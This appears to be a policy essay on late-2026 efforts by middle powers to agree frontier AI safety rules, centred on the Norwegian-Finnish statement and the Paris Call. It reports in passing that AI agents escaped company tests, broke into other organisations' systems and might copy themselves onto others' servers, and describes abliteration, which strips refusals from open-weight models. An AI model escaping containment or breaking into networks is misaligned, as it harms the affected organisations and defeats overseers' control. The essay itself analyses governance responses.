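Transatlantic cooperation has survived mainly where neither side has to accept the other's rules for technology companies. The United States and the EU both belong to Pax Silica and to the Network of safety institutes, which Christoph says is developing common approaches to evaluation and documentation. In April, the Atlantic Council considered a grand agreement on AI unfeasible and saw better prospects in narrower subjects where interests are closer, such as older types of chips.

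The most recent sign of transatlantic coordination is the US-EU dialogue on China, which met in Brussels in early December for the first time since September 2024. Allison Hooker, the American under secretary of state for political affairs, and Olof Skoog, a senior official in the EU's diplomatic service, led the eighth round. According to El Balad's summary of the State Department's statement, they compared their assessments of China, discussed economic security and foreign policy, and promised to work together more closely. The summary does not mention AI or any new agreement.

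The dialogue began in 2020, during Trump's first term, and grew under Biden to include standards for future technologies. The two sides have partly swapped positions since then. Noah Barkin of the research firm Rhodium Group, quoted in UA.News' *US and EU to resume talks on China*, says American officials were trying in 2024 to persuade a cautious EU to take the economic risks from China more seriously. He now finds the European strategy more coherent and the American signals conflicting.

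Germany's change of position partly explains this. Steptoe's *EU Momentum For Economic Security Tools Grows* (2026) describes how Berlin moved towards the tougher French line on trade with China during the year. In October, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed a way to exclude Chinese companies quickly from the EU market. But in the same month the EU reached its own trade agreement with Beijing, which includes export licences for rare earths, so like Washington it is keeping its options open with China.

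The diplomats met in Brussels amid long-running transatlantic disputes. A week earlier, the United States had proposed new tariffs on European goods, accusing the EU of having too much industrial capacity. Congress is also considering a bill that could force ASML to stop supplying and servicing equipment in China. Under such a law, Europeans would no longer control a decision about this European company's largest source of influence.

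Chinese open-weight models would be a more promising subject for the next round. Both governments worry about them, neither can recall them, and American and European testers could compare results without asking any American company for confidential information.

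## September to December 2026: middle powers seek common safety rules

The European Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 because it had a law to enforce. Most other middle powers had no law on frontier models, and that autumn they began looking for shared rules. Norway and Finland published a voluntary declaration in September, and seven weeks later France published another.

### The Norwegian-Finnish statement

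Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its 22 signatories come from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, so one more had probably joined.

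Støre told the newspaper VG that he acted because people at AI companies had voiced concern about their increasingly capable systems, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The summer's break-ins had also made the danger easier to explain. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* adds Meta to the companies whose models had hacked other organisations during tests. The leaders made demands of three groups:

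- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should build on existing bodies and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

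The leaders addressed their demand for mandatory testing to companies and did not promise to legislate, although only a government can make a test mandatory. Their statement also does not call for slower development, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all urged earlier that month.

Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement sets no thresholds and creates no agency. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a store of it, but a model's dangerous abilities can be found only by testing for them. An AI agency would therefore need agreed tests and access to unreleased models in American and Chinese laboratories.

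The United States, China, Britain, France, India, Japan and South Korea did not sign at the launch. Of the ten founding members of the Network of safety institutes, only Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU (through the Commission) signed. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit the EU's member states, and only eight of the 27 signed for themselves.

More than 30 political leaders have separately called for an international AI agency. Their demand is firmer than that of the Norwegian-Finnish signatories, who only want UN members to explore the idea.

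Mark Carney, who signed for Canada, has also talked to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI, as Karadeglija reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. Members of that board, including the United States and China, agree on standards for the financial system, promise to apply them at home and review each other's progress, but the board cannot pass laws. An AI version could also start without a treaty. However, the United States and China both supported the financial board after the 2008 crisis, whereas Trump rejected global control of AI the day after Støre and Stubb launched their statement. Canada's own AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation when reporters asked whether the country was leading the international effort.

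### Who signed in Paris and who only took part

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives these signatories:

- **States:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
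- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- **Civil society:** AI Safety Connect, the French think tank Ifri, SaferAI and LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation

Five of the six states had already signed the September statement, so France was the only new government. The more important new signatories were companies, including Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems four months earlier. Google and Meta did not sign, nor did any Chinese company.

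Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the meeting, as did Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary. Representatives of the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, also attended. The French presidency's list of participants, reported in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), includes no EU representative, although the EU already enforces rules on most of the subjects in the Call.

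The status of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone is slightly uncertain. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next morning, names all three as signatories and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. It lists the same nine states whose leaders took part, so a Dutch official may have copied the wrong list. Alternatively, the three governments may have joined overnight, since the declaration was open to new signatures, and Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first supporters. But Stanciuc still gave the six names on the evening of 10 November, so six is the safer count.

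Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). This may explain why Japan attended without signing. Britain's Andy Burnham offered his safety institute's expertise and raised his G20 plans. Three days later, Britain and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers AI security and international governance among other subjects.

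### What the Paris Call promises

None of the promises in the Call is legally binding, and none has a date. The table compares them with the main commitments from earlier summits.

| Subject | Promise | What is new | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Developers will support it "where appropriate" | Governments and developers plan a common framework | Thresholds and a right of access |
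| Publication of results | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format | A shared public repository | A host and a test for what is sensitive |
| Incident alerts | Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information | Warning signs count as well as accidents | A time limit and a recipient |
| Interrupting models | Developers will build ways to shut down models they control | It covers training and internal use | A rule on when to use them |
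| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | A specific duty for governments | Protection where the employer is based |
| Liability | Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible | Harm that crosses borders | Any rule on who pays |

In the clause on independent evaluation, developers promise to support outside evaluators only where this is "proportionate to the risk" and in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that already shows some models to Britain's institute could sign without changing anything. Elsewhere in the Call, the signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, along with third-party evaluation. This promise is much stronger, but only in countries that have such standards. OpenAI must obey the AI Act in the Netherlands with or without the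 Call, and it has nothing to comply with in a country that has no standard for frontier models.

The September demand for mandatory testing before deployment no longer appears, although five of the six states had signed it. The risk thresholds from the Seoul commitments are also missing.

The publication clause could do more good than its modest wording suggests. Developers now describe their tests in their own terms, so a buyer cannot easily tell whether one company's model resists misuse better than another's. A standard format would let buyers compare them. But a developer that decides for itself what counts as sensitive could withhold its worst results. Some results do have to stay secret, such as a working method for defeating a model's safeguards, so a sensible rule would let developers withhold the method but still require them to publish the score.

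The signatories promise only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help with incident alerts. The Call does not specify whom a developer should contact, or how soon, if its agent escaped and entered a Norwegian hospital's network. Developers that signed the EU's Code of Practice already have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The Call's useful addition is the phrase "material precursor signals of serious harm", which covers near misses that no victim would notice, though the signatories have not said what makes a signal material.

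The promise to build **means of interrupting models** is the most concrete in the Call, and it addresses the summer's break-ins because they began during tests inside the companies. The phrase "within their control" limits the promise. Mistral cannot switch off an open-weight model that a customer has downloaded, and OpenAI might not be able to switch off a copy that an agent had made on somebody else's server. A shutdown mechanism is also useless until someone notices the problem, and the developers only "recognize the importance" of real-time monitoring.

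The developers are similarly cautious about abliteration, a technique for editing an open-weight model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. They acknowledge the risk and say that measures against it must preserve the benefits of open weights, but no one has a reliable way to reduce the risk while keeping those benefits. Several signatories, including Mistral and Hugging Face, depend on open models for much of their business and had good reason to avoid a firmer promise.

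The whistleblower clause lets employees and others report large-scale risks to governments "without fear of legal or professional retaliation". Most of the staff who would know about a dangerous model at OpenAI or Anthropic work in the United States, which did not sign. Canada could receive a warning from an engineer in San Francisco but could not stop her employer from firing or suing her. The clause would do more to protect staff in the companies' foreign offices if the host country changed its law.

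On **liability**, governments agree only that the law should be clearer. If an American company's AI agent shut down a Finnish port, the port would need to know which country's courts could hear its claim, whether it had to prove that the developer was careless, and whether a judgment would be enforceable in America. The Call leaves these questions open. One reason it gives for settling them is legal certainty for companies, which a low cap on damages would provide while leaving victims to bear most of their losses. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposal for an EU law on AI liability.

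A late change to the text added "verification" to the areas where results are urgent. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy include it, but the Canadian copy lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Neither the French nor the Dutch text includes a method for verifying that a company has kept its commitments.

### Why France changed its emphasis

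The Call names cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and loss of control. The declaration from France's February 2025 summit named none of these, and the summit's organiser had compared such worries to science fiction. Macron has since told the newspaper Les Echos that France is helping to create the beginnings of regulation for frontier AI, according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron appelle à interdire l'IA présentant un risque pour les enfants* (2026).

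Events explain much of this. In June, the American order against Anthropic showed that Washington considered frontier models dangerous enough to withhold from allies. Macron responded at the G7 in Évian by urging democracies to regulate these models together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called there for an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, according to SecurityWeek. A month later, agents began escaping from tests, and it became hard to keep dismissing loss of control as science fiction after it harmed a company with French founders.

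France also gains from hosting the discussion, because a government that convenes the talks can stay important without leading in AI development. In September, Carney stood beside Macron in the French islands of Saint-Pierre and Miquelon and named the United States, China, France and Canada as the countries at the forefront of AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. That list overstates the position of France and Canada, since American and Chinese companies build the leading models.

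France has changed its language more than its policy. The Call is voluntary, protects open-weight development, and places no duty on Mistral that would slow the company down. Macron asked for more in a separate charter, which OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to join. He told Les Echos that under the charter, companies would accept the principle of an audit and certification before they put models in the hands of children. The Call includes no comparable check before release for models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

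### Critics and organisers

Others shared the French group CeSIA's doubts about the Call's force. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he objected to nothing in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before."

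Canada illustrates his worry. Shortly before the Call, Carney announced that his government would invest $1.6 billion in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. The government would therefore have a financial interest in the success of a developer it oversees, and that developer would face no penalties for breaking its promises.

The French presidency defends the Call as the first declaration to bring together commitments from companies for a coordinated international response. Sixteen companies had already made more exact commitments at Seoul, which the Call itself cites, so the claim is wrong about company promises. But companies and governments signed separate documents at Seoul and the same one in Paris, so each side made its promises in front of the other. Macron's description of the Call as a beginning is more defensible. Governments can later write a common test format or a definition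 of an incident into law, which will be easier if companies have already agreed to it.

The record of the Seoul commitments suggests that the most important criticism is that the Paris signatories set no date for the first entries in their repository. The Seoul commitments had no penalties either, yet many companies published safety frameworks by February 2025, because they had agreed to a deadline and anyone could see who had missed it. The Paris signatories could have set a date at no legal risk, and without one nobody can say that they are late.

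### Market access in return for safety tests

LaForge and Orr propose a firmer approach that makes market access conditional on safety tests. A developer that refused or failed the tests could not sell the model in the participating countries. The proposal's merits depend on how governments would settle four practical questions.

The six Paris signatories have a combined economy about a quarter the size of America's. The whole EU's is about two thirds the size, and with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia the total would exceed America's. A coalition that began with the Paris signatories would need the EU almost at once, for a legal reason as well as for its size. France, Finland and the Netherlands share a single market, and the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, so none of the three could easily impose such a condition on access to its market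 by itself.

A test that set a limit on ability would keep out the models that defenders most want. A better test would measure whether a model's safeguards hold, whether it stays inside a secure test environment and whether its developer can stop it. For an open-weight model, testers would have to remove the safeguards first, since any user can. Some Chinese models would probably fail such a test. A future Mistral model might also fail, and France's response would show whether it was serious about the test.

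Of the bodies that could certify models, Britain's institute has the most experience, but in September the White House got American companies to withhold their models from it. The EU has legal powers but too few staff. It would be simplest for each country to accept certificates from any approved institute, but developers would then choose the most lenient one, so two institutes should have to agree. The institutes' joint trial in 2024 showed that they would also need to use identical methods.

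**What if a company withdraws?** Suppose a developer earns a profit of €200 million a year in each country that might join. Passing the test costs it €700 million a year in staff and delayed sales, however many countries require it. If only three countries require the test, leaving them costs €600 million a year, so the company leaves. If a fourth joins, leaving costs €800 million, so the company takes the test. Until a fourth country joined, the first three would lose the model and get no extra safety.

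Treaties often solve this problem with a clause that delays their effect until enough countries have ratified. The minimum here should be five, so that four would still be enough if Washington persuaded one member to drop out. In practice the margin would have to be larger, because the United States has threatened tariffs over much milder digital rules.

Withdrawal would also hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. Power companies and banks would lose their best defensive tools, as they did in June, but this time their own governments would be responsible. An exemption for vetted cyber defenders would reduce the damage. A closed market also does not stop an agent that escapes in California from breaking into a server in Oslo. Conditional access makes countries safer only if developers change how they build and test models everywhere, so the coalition has to be large enough that developers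 would rather accept the test than leave.

Gideon Rachman, the chief foreign affairs columnist of the Financial Times, is sceptical about middle-power projects. The autumn's signatures partly support his view. Germany, Australia and Singapore signed the September statement but were not on either list of Paris signatories. France was among the Paris signatories but did not sign in September, and India and South Korea appear on none of the lists. If these governments cannot all sign a voluntary text, they will struggle to close their markets together under American pressure. Each also has its own interests to protect, such as Britain's access to unreleased models or Canada's stake in Cohere.

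Conditional access, however, requires much less of its members than the joint laboratories proposed earlier in the year. They would not have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars or obtain American chips, and the EU, which would supply most of the market, already has an enforcement office. Rachman's doubts therefore apply more to a new coalition of equals than to a European rule that other countries adopt one at a time. The European rule is less ambitious and more likely to work, but it would give the other countries little say over the test.

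### Separate channels to Beijing

China has signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call, so middle powers that want its cooperation have to seek it separately. The Netherlands signed both texts and then issued a joint statement with China on 25 November, sixteen days after the Paris meeting. The Dutch have more at stake with China than most, because of ASML's sales there and the recent Nexperia dispute.

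Either government can abandon a joint statement of this kind without penalty. Its value would lie in practical contacts. The Netherlands is not part of the incident channel between the US and China, so it would help if a Dutch official knew whom to call in Beijing to ask directly whether a Chinese model was behind an intrusion, even if the Dutch and Chinese governments agreed on nothing else.

Beijing may prefer such conversations to common rules. It can offer each government something different, and a country that fears losing its Chinese market may hesitate to support a safety test that Chinese models would fail. Coalition members could limit this problem by telling each other what they discuss with Beijing. Kazakhstan might be a useful go-between, since it signed the September statement and is a founding member of WAICO, China's new AI organisation.

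### The deadline and the Geneva summit

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. In September he had welcomed the Norwegian-Finnish statement and its idea of an institution that could set standards. He cannot compel governments to meet his deadline. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press for it.

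A year is very short compared with the time it took to create the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body to which Støre compared the plan. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953, but it did not come into existence until July 1957, even with both the United States and the Soviet Union involved in the negotiations. A framework of agreed definitions and reporting rules might be possible by November 2027, but an agency with inspectors almost certainly is not.

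The General Assembly could create a new body by majority vote, without American consent, but it could not force laboratories in San Francisco or Hangzhou to give that body access. Independent oversight in Guterres's sense would therefore need the cooperation of the United States and China, which both declined to sign either text.

Norway has promised to make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs digital cooperation among the eight Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). All but Sweden and Lithuania signed the September statement. These small, wealthy neighbours could quickly agree on a common incident form and test it before anyone proposed it to the world.

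The next global AI summit will be held in Geneva in June 2027, seven months after the Paris Call and five months before Guterres's deadline. By then, the Paris signatories should be able to do three things without US or Chinese permission: publish comparable test results for at least one frontier model, name an office that receives incident alerts around the clock, and say which of them have changed their whistleblower laws.
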